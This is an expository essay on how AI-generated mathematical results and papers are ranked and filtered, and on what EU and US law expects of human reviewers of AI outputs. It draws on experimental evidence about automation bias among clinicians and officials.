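The list includes the Collatz and Černý conjectures. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The Černý conjecture is about how many instructions it takes to reset a simple machine when nobody knows what state it is in. Suppose models compare the two 20 times and pick Collatz 15 times. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so we can set Černý's at 1. The best estimate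 of Collatz's strength is then 15/5 = 3, because 3/(3 + 1) is the observed 75%.

ProofAtlas also gives each family of models a weight. OpenAI's models and Claude get 1.00, while two Chinese families, GLM and DeepSeek, get 0.95 and 0.90. Suppose OpenAI's models made ten of the comparisons and chose Collatz eight times, while DeepSeek made the other ten and chose it seven times. If the weights multiply the counts, Collatz gets 8 + 0.9 × 7 = 14.3 and Černý gets 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so the strength of Collatz rises from 3 to 3.04. Weights this close together hardly affect the result, and ProofAtlas calls them "modeling choices, not measured probabilities of correctness".

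A pool of 1,273 problems contains 809,628 pairs, but a Bradley–Terry model can rank the problems without a comparison of every pair. If Collatz is three times as strong as Černý, and Černý is twice as strong as a third problem, the model predicts that Collatz will beat the third problem by odds of 6 to 1. This assumes that importance can be measured on a single scale, which is doubtful. For example, the AI models might judge problems A, B and C equally often by centrality, fame and practical impact. The order might be A, B, C by centrality; B, C, A by fame; and C, A, B by impact. A would then beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each two times in three. The best fit gives all three the same strength, although a reader who cares about practical impact should clearly start with C.

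ProofAtlas estimates how uncertain its ranks are with a *bootstrap*. A program draws a new set of comparisons at random from those the models have already made, allowing repeats, then fits the scores again, and repeats this 1,000 times. In the Collatz example, most redrawn sets of 20 would contain between 12 and 18 choices for Collatz, which puts its strength between 1.5 and 9. The range shows how much the result depends on which comparisons the models happened to make. It can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, because every redrawn set contains the same mistake. If all four model families overrate famous problems, more comparisons will only narrow the range around the wrong rank.

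ProofAtlas warns readers that the ranking is "not an expert consensus", and that it doesn't forecast which problems people or machines will solve next.

### Counting mentions

In December djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and no earlier year had more than four. The ranking also made it possible to test the belief that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same proportion, 21%, in the October release.

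A count of mentions records what mathematicians wrote about, while a model's choice between two problems is closer to a guess at what they would say. But mentioning a problem takes little effort, and someone may name the Riemann hypothesis in an opening paragraph just to make a minor lemma seem relevant. Problems in large fields also get more mentions because those fields produce more papers, while a problem posed last year has hardly any. Mentions of a question without an agreed name are difficult to count at all.

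Language models can avoid some of these faults, since they can compare two problems from their exact statements even if one is new. But they learned much of their mathematics from the published literature, and ProofAtlas counts fame as part of importance. The two rankings are therefore not independent, and agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right.

Both also rank questions, but a reader with a stack of papers needs to know how much the answers matter. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, mattered largely for its consequences. It implies that for a whole group of optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximate answer than current methods give is intractable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, commented on the result in messages that her husband Aaronson published. She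 noted that OpenAI also had direct proofs for the main applications, which bypass the conjecture. Some of the conjecture's importance had come from those applications, and a rank assigned beforehand can't reflect the fact that they no longer need it.

Epoch AI, by contrast, has working mathematicians propose open problems for its collection, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews how notable they are. To reach even the lowest of the four tiers, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Anyone can check both facts, and they are evidence that people thought the problem worth some effort. But the collection includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, so it leaves out every problem whose solution an expert would have to read, however important.

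### What a filter does to the last word

Tao (2026) compared good problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, because most of the endless possible questions would teach nobody anything. An AI system that poses its own questions could produce any number of correct answers that hardly anyone needs. Somebody or something then has to pick out the useful answers before a person reads them. When a machine does this, by filtering or ranking, it is called *pre-selection*.

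Suppose a system produces 4,000 results, of which 200 matter. A filter passes 80% of those 200 and 10% of the others. A reviewer reads everything the filter passes, and accepts 70% of the results that matter and 20% of those that don't.

| Stage | Results that matter | Results that don't | Share that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Passed by the filter | 160 | 380 | 30% |
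| Accepted by the reviewer | 112 | 76 | 60% |

The reviewer sees 540 results and approves 188. At an hour per result, the review takes her a little over three months, while reading all 4,000 would have taken about two years. She rejects 48 results that matter, though a colleague who disagrees could still argue for them. The filter removes another 40 that matter, and nobody knows they exist.

No result gets through without the reviewer's final approval, but the AI filter does more of the selecting. The filter multiplies the odds that a result matters by 80/10 = 8, and the reviewer multiplies them by 70/20 = 3.5. Without the filter, she would approve 900 results, and only 16% of them would matter.

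Her record can also improve while the filter blocks more important results. If the office tightens the filter so that it passes 60% of the results that matter and 3% of the rest, she sees 234 results and approves about 107, of which 79% matter. An office that judged the arrangement by the quality of what it approves would see an improvement, even though the number of important results she never sees has doubled from 40 to 80.

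The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges filtered results as well as any others. She may not, because the trivial results that get past a filter are likely to be the ones that look important. If she accepts 40% of them instead of 20%, only 42% of the results she approves will matter. The filter also probably doesn't remove important results at random. If it learned from scientists' ratings, which favor familiar ideas, it would tend to remove the unfamiliar ones.

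A system of this kind already exists for machine-written papers. FARS, an automated research system, started on 12 February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers in more than 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents interactive charts to help people decide which of the first 103 to read. One chart plots each paper's novelty against its score from an automated reviewer, so that a person can start with papers that do well on both.

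About 76% of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the score does little to separate most of them. The novelty measure compares each paper only with the rest of the collection, so a paper that rediscovers a result from 1998 will look novel if the other 102 are about something else. Pal and Mueller don't present their charts as a substitute for expert review. They write that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review and can't fully assess scientific significance. Even so, a scientist with time for ten papers will probably read the ten that the charts make most prominent.

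AI can also pre-select what people see within a single paper. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, to state what one central component was supposed to achieve, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. She knows the subject well enough to notice if the answer makes no sense, but a less expert reader would be judging Astra's version of the proof rather than the original.

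### More than reviewers can read

People accept such filters because the alternative is often not to read the work at all. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) collects figures on the pressure readers face. In a set of more than two million preprints, authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. About one in twenty papers accepted at two large computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented and that reviewers had missed.

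Some peer reviewers have used AI to write their reviews. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI. If those reviews were spread at random, about half of the papers with three reviews had at least one written by AI. The person who makes the final decision on such a paper may believe that three specialists have read it.

*Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) likens the flood of papers and reviews to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can answer, and extends the comparison to software security. There, the flood has strained volunteers who maintain free software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports the project had received that year were AI-generated junk, and that only about one report in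 twenty had identified a real vulnerability. In January 2026 he announced that the project would stop paying rewards for such reports.

AI systems have since become much better at finding real flaws, but this saves maintainers less work than one might expect, because they have to patch real flaws while they can simply reject false reports. Naito notes more generally that the work of responding grows with the number of outputs people accept. Errors can also increase. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while its output grows from 1,000 items to 10,000, errors double from 100 to 200.

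Naito points out that if V items arrive in a given period and each takes L hours to review properly, the reviewers need at least V × L hours. When they have fewer, they skip some items or read them all less carefully. Patent offices provide some evidence of less careful reading. Examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted, and research that Naito cites found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid on average.

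If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only about 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3). If the number of reviewers stays the same, cutting the growth rate to 15% makes the remaining time before the overload almost 1.9 times as long. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit how fast work arrives.

### Limits that ignore content

An institution that limits submissions has to decide which ones to admit. Asking people to choose the best uses up the reviewing time it wanted to save, while asking an AI system brings back the errors that the reviewers were there to catch. Naito proposes to avoid both problems by not judging content at all.

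Under this scheme, an office counts features such as pages and references, and divides each count by the median for the field. It replaces any ratio below 1 with 1 and multiplies the ratios together, using exponents if some features should count for more. A submission with twice the median on three features scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median on one feature and a fifth of it on the other two scores 10, because the two low ratios count as 1. A submission at or below the median on every feature scores 1 and goes straight into the queue, as long as the submitter has not exceeded a set allowance.

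The others take a slower route, where a verified person has to wait for each submission. Naito prefers waiting to a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people. The office also caps its reviewers' total hours, so that more submissions lead to a longer queue rather than hastier reading.

People will try to get around any such rule. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A language model can now compress a long document to fit almost any limit. Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, it postpones overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone, but in most of them it has no advantage if its effect on the workload wears off within about six years.

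A length-based score also doesn't measure importance. Without Naito's exclusion for work that a machine can verify, the 199-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would have had to wait while a trivial four-page paper was admitted immediately. The exclusion would not spare a long medical study. In the earlier example, a reviewer with time for 540 of the 4,000 results would see about 27 of the 200 that matter if results were admitted without regard to content. With the filter, she saw 160.

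This comparison is unfair to the scheme in one respect, because it ignores how submitters would respond to a limit. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two submissions a month. At that rate, OpenAI would need 30 years to post its 722 manuscripts. A company in that position would have to choose its best work, and authors' rankings of their own papers carry some information. The limit would make submitters do the selecting. They might well use an AI system to do it, but they would at least bear some of the consequences of choosing badly.

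### For and against a machine judge

Machine judges have the advantage of consistency. Two committees at the same conference disagree on about a quarter of the papers, while a program can apply the same instructions to all 1,273 problems in the ProofAtlas pool. Their breadth may matter even more. The pool includes Cannon's conjecture, in geometry, and the capacity of the binary deletion channel, which concerns sending messages over a line that loses some of the bits. Few mathematicians could say which of the two matters more, and those who could would have little time to compare the other 809,627 pairs of problems.

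A machine ranking can also be easier to criticise than a committee's decision. ProofAtlas lets anyone download the ranking and the changes since the previous edition, and it keeps solved problems available with their original ranks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, by contrast, normally keeps its deliberations secret for decades.

Those who distrust machine judges can point out that several models are less independent than several people. Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between four model families may amount to little more than one opinion. There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI's models are tied with Claude for the highest weight in a ranking that commentators then used to measure OpenAI's achievement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's models favoured problems that OpenAI could solve, and ProofAtlas could check by ranking the problems again without those models.

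Imitation of past taste is harder to correct. The models learned what mathematicians have considered important, which is a reasonable guide for an old problem in a settled field but a poor one for something like the first CRISPR repeats, which almost nobody was writing about. The ranking may also reinforce itself. A doctoral student who chooses a problem from the top of the list will write papers that mention it. Those papers raise its position in a count like djbinder's, and the next generation of models trains on them. After a few rounds, the problem would look more important by both measures even if nobody had found a new reason to want the answer.

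The accuracy of machine judges can't be measured directly, because no list of problems exists with their true importance marked. This is presumably why ProofAtlas had to choose its weights. The usual substitute is to measure agreement with experts, although a model that agreed with them perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. The models in Bao and colleagues' survey did only slightly better than guessing on this measure.

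Whether to use a machine ranking therefore depends largely on what happens to the items at the bottom. A mathematician who uses the ProofAtlas list to decide what to read first loses little if the list is wrong, because the other papers are still available. A journal that let a model reject manuscripts before an editor saw them would lose more from a mistake, and it would not discover the mistake unless someone read a random sample of the rejections.

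### Who checks the ranker

Anyone who relies on a ranking needs a reason to trust it. They could have a second AI system check it, but then they would need a reason to trust the second system, and adding a third would raise the same problem. Naito uses this regress to object to the proposal that AI should verify AI. Naito argues that if a person is accountable for the result, approval based on an unverified verifier "certifies what has not been reviewed".

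This regress applies to human judges as well as machine ones. An editor trusts a referee because of the referee's reputation, which rests on the opinions of other specialists, whose judgement nobody has tested either. If the regress disqualified machine rankers, it would also disqualify the human panels they might replace.

For formal proofs, the need to check each checker ends early, at a small kernel that people can read. A ranking system has no equivalent part that someone could inspect to see whether its criteria for importance are sound.

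Later events offer a partial check on a ranker's judgement. If it puts an obscure method near the top and researchers in three other fields are using that method five years later, that counts in the ranker's favour. But results at the top of a list get more readers, and so more users, whatever their merit. Testing a ranker on past discoveries would be quicker, but such a test can't show whether a model that has read about CRISPR would have picked out the odd DNA repeats reported in 1987. Developers could train a model only on older texts, but they would then be testing a different model from the one that ranks current results.

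These checks help determine what serves an aim. People can settle which aims should count by deciding. Whoever designed the ProofAtlas ranking decided that fame should be part of importance, and comparing more problems could not show whether that was right. A mathematician who thinks fame is irrelevant can say so without a better model, and she can take fame out of the instructions, run the comparisons again and see which problems drop.

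## What the law asks of a human reviewer, and what reviewers achieve

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have included a human reviewer in their rules for cases where AI affects people who can't simply ignore it. A family's housing benefit may depend on a flagged tax record, and a patient may not know that their doctor is following a program's advice, whereas a mathematician who distrusts a machine ranking can ignore it. The rules protect health, safety and rights, so they don't help an editor choose between two theorems. The reviewer mostly has to judge whether an output is correct and whether to act on it.

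### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, or are safety components of such products. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The housing office's software would almost certainly be high-risk, because it helps a public authority decide whether to withdraw a benefit.

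Article 14 deals with human oversight. It requires the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amended text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
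- remain aware of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If national or EU lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

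Article 26(2) separately requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties assume that a reviewer with good instructions, a clear screen and a warning about automation bias should be able to tell when the system has gone wrong. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch or require anyone to measure that share.

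None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. One reason was a lack of *harmonised standards*, technical documents that set out how to comply. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The human oversight requirement for AI in medical devices is still more than a year and a half away, although Lotz and Wenzel describe oversight in clinical pathology as something the AI Act already demands.

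Guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain which systems are high-risk but leave how to meet the requirements to later guidelines. They aren't binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports the Commission's view in the draft that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person reviews its output, because adding a person doesn't change what the system is for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore can't escape the Act by promising that a recruiter will look at every ranking.

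Exceptions cover systems with minor roles, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. Programs that extract details from CVs or schedule interviews can qualify, but programs that score applicants' answers can't. The provider decides whether an exception applies, and must document its reasons and register the system.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

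Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think it is the first cognitive bias to appear explicitly in any EU law, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. During the debates, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop isn't a feasible corrective in every case and cited experiments to support this, but the final recitals omit the warning.

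Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty falls only on the provider, when the deployer should at least share it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. But people also follow a machine too readily when they are tired, have too many cases or don't expect to answer for the outcome, and the deployer controls most of those conditions. The software company that supplies the housing office can put a warning on every letter, but it can't stop a manager from expecting two hundred letters by lunchtime. They argue that Article 26 should oblige deployers to address the causes they control, though its text doesn't mention automation bias.

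They also doubt that a court could easily prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't show that the reviewer was biased, because she might have made the same mistake without the machine. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which would cost too much to repeat for a lawsuit. The most practical evidence would probably be an expert's opinion of the working conditions, based on records such as the time stamps on each decision. If a caseworker approved forty letters at ten-second intervals, an expert could conclude without an experiment that she hadn't read them.

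Showing that a reviewer wrongly followed the machine also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. A provider states that its system is fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. It would have passed with one more woman, so the employer may reasonably decide the selection was fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. The provider, the employer and a judge could therefore each use a different standard for what the reviewer should have done.

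A provider anxious to comply might encourage people to doubt its system too much. If each letter carries a prominent warning that the figures may be wrong, the caseworker may start rejecting correct ones. Psychologists have documented this opposite tendency, which they call *algorithm aversion*. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this risk, accepting some extra human error so that decisions stay with people. They want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases that the Act doesn't mention.

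### A loan refusal in Germany

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

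Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If any human involvement were enough to exempt a decision, a company could avoid the article by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them, so regulators look for more. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that a decision is solely automated when it lacks "meaningful and active human participation".

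The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete some that she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

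The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement: OQ could be refused a loan without getting an explanation of her score. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA didn't have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this ruling depended heavily on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". According to Laux and Ruschemeier, it makes no difference that the lender's employee has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions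 under the GDPR.

The ruling rightly looks at what reviewers do rather than at their job descriptions. But following a score in almost all cases doesn't show whether a reviewer is good at catching its mistakes. Suppose a score gives the right answer for 97 of every 100 applicants. A perfect loan officer would agree with it 97 times and catch all three mistakes. An officer who overrides three applications at random would also agree 97 times, but would catch a mistake only about once in every 1,100 applications. Telling them apart requires knowing whether their overrides fall on the wrong answers, which is what discrimination measures.

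The Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in a separate package on data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would make the article weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a first compromise draft among the member states had dropped the idea.

### The American exemption for clinical software

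In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise doctors from the rules for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. An exempt program may display or analyse medical information and make recommendations to a health professional, but it must let her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. It also may not analyse medical images or signals. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug might therefore qualify, but SPARK wouldn't, because it analyses images of tumour tissue.

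The FDA explained in its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, what a professional needs for such a review. The developer should describe in plain language how the program arrives at its advice, what data it was built on and how well it performed in tests. The agency also mentioned automation bias and said that software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a doctor who has to act within minutes can't review the advice independently.

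A January 2026 revision relaxed some of this. The earlier guidance expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That makes sense when there is only one good treatment, but if the software is wrong about this, the doctor has no list of alternatives in which she might notice a better one. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers did better than others when the model's initial answer was wrong.

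The American rule relies more heavily on the reviewer than the European rules do. Under the AI Act, human review is one safeguard alongside testing, record-keeping and risk management. Under the Cures Act, the FDA doesn't check the software first because doctors are expected to be able to judge its advice, so if they can't, nobody has checked it.

The word "basis" is also harder to apply to a language model than to the software of 2016. A program that applied a published dosing rule could display the rule. A language model can cite a guideline and write a plausible paragraph about it, but that paragraph may not show how the model arrived at its advice. The doctor can check whether the guideline supports the recommendation, but she has to read the patient's notes herself to find out whether the model ignored something in them.

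### Four conditions for effective oversight

None of these laws defines effective or meaningful oversight in much detail. Sterz and colleagues (2024), a group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists, proposed a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. For that, they argue, the person in charge needs:

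1. enough causal power over the system and its effects
2. suitable access to knowledge about the relevant aspects of the situation
3. self-control
4. intentions that fit the role

Each can fail separately. A nurse who sees that a dosing program is wrong but can't stop the pump lacks power. A caseworker at the end of a ten-hour shift may know how to check a letter but be too exhausted to do it, which is a failure of self-control. A caseworker whose bonus depends on how many letters she clears may have the wrong intentions.

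Now suppose that the caseworker can cancel any letter, is rested and wants families to receive what they are entitled to, but lacks the knowledge to judge the letters. Her screen shows the household's declared income, the tax office's figure and the draft letter. It doesn't show that the family reported the change last month, because that message is in another department's inbox. She sees that the two figures differ and approves the letter. Her care and goodwill don't help her spot mistakes, because a correct letter and a mistaken one look the same to her. If she cancelled every tenth letter, she would cancel the same share of correct letters as mistaken ones.

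If the reviewer realises what she is missing, she could find it out by telephoning the family or the other department, but the office has to give her time to do so. If she doesn't realise it, the warning about automation bias that Article 14 requires won't help much, because she will know to be careful with the letter but not what to look for.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that their conditions amount to moral responsibility together with fitting intentions. If so, a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge through no fault of her own is ineffective, but she is also not to blame for what she approves. In *meaningful oversight*, the reviewer has the knowledge, information, time and power to change the outcome, and does change it when it is wrong. This definition is more demanding than theirs because it includes what the reviewer does. Experiments can test whether reviewers meet it.

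### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Some of the best evidence on human reviewers comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and control the AI suggestions they see. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious the findings in 50 mammograms were, using the standard scale. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some of them wrong.

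| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions they received were good. When the suggestions were bad, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still wrong more than half the time. The difference fits the idea that reviewers need knowledge most.

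The drafters of Article 14 relied on reviewers' awareness, and a more recent trial tested something similar. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors received the model's advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

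The doctors given sound advice scored 85% on average, and those given altered advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. Consulting the advice was optional, and all the doctors had been taught that it could be wrong. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the altered advice from lowering scores.

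The American exemption relies on explanations, which have also been tested fairly directly. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from descriptions and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably good model raised this by about 3 percentage points. Some clinicians instead saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to always diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and their accuracy fell by 11 points.

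Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used. With the biased model, the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which should have alerted the clinicians to the problem. Their accuracy still fell by 9 points, compared with 11 without the image, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They could see, in a sense, what the advice was based on, but didn't recognise that the basis was bad. The highlighting was crude, and a written explanation that cites a guideline would be easier to check. But Naito, citing research on automation bias, notes that attempts to reduce it with explanations have often failed. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies in 2025, warn that some explanations may even increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals.

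Some experiments find smaller effects. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

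These experiments differ from clinical work in two ways, which have opposite effects on how much doctors rely on the AI. A doctor reading an invented case can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test, so she depends on the advice more than she would on a ward. But the AI in Qazi's trial was wrong in half the cases for the doctors who received altered advice. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, and Naito points out that when errors are rare, reviewers tend to check less and miss a larger share of them. A doctor who has seen three hundred good recommendations in a row may well be less alert to the next one than a doctor in an experiment.

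### Whether the pair does better than either alone

A reviewer who sometimes follows bad advice may still improve the final result. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of human–AI experiments pooled 370 results. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved choosing between options, which is what most reviewers do. Results were better when people created something, such as a text or an image.

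Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the outcome. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's. Since the pairs did worst when the AI was better than the person, stronger models should make it harder for a reviewer to add anything on tasks like these. However, this comparison is with an AI acting alone, which the law or ordinary caution rules out in many hospitals and public offices. The relevant finding for those places is that people did better with AI than without it.

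The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which AI first sorted the mammograms by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, two read those with high scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Results published in 2026 also counted cancers found between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so the new procedure was at least as safe.

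MASAI is consistent with the experiments on wrong advice, because it didn't measure what radiologists did when the AI was wrong. They may have followed some bad suggestions, but the gains from good suggestions, and from a second reading where it was most useful, evidently outweighed any harm. We also can't infer much from an average result about a patient whose cancer the AI scored as low-risk, and whose mammogram therefore had one reader instead of two.

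### Officials and their overrides

Experiments can't easily reproduce an official's workload or her worries about her manager. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff at job centres were formally allowed to change the computer's choice, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. As the loan officers show, that figure alone doesn't prove that the staff were careless, because the system might have been right. Researchers who studied the job centres found other explanations, including a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

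Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, a call worker there decides whether to open an investigation. A computer model scores, from 1 to 20, the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The workers changed their decisions in response to the tool, but were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong.

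Nobody had told the workers about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that didn't depend on the score. The caseworker in the housing office had no such evidence. In a later study of the same county, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that decisions by the model alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

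Officials don't always trust a machine more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction they thought came from an algorithm than one they thought came from a human expert. In one of the earlier experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whatever its source, but the civil servants didn't show this pattern. They may have been unusually careful, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

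### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, as much of the experimental evidence suggests, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to use software they otherwise couldn't justify. An official who would never let a faulty program stop benefit payments on its own may accept it if a caseworker has to approve each decision. If the caseworker can't catch its mistakes, the program is now in use and families are no safer than if it ran alone. The agency and the vendor can also blame her when something goes wrong.

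This second fault is the more original part of the argument. It applies even if reviewers are useful, provided they are less effective than the people who approve the software believe. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner on this overconfidence: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

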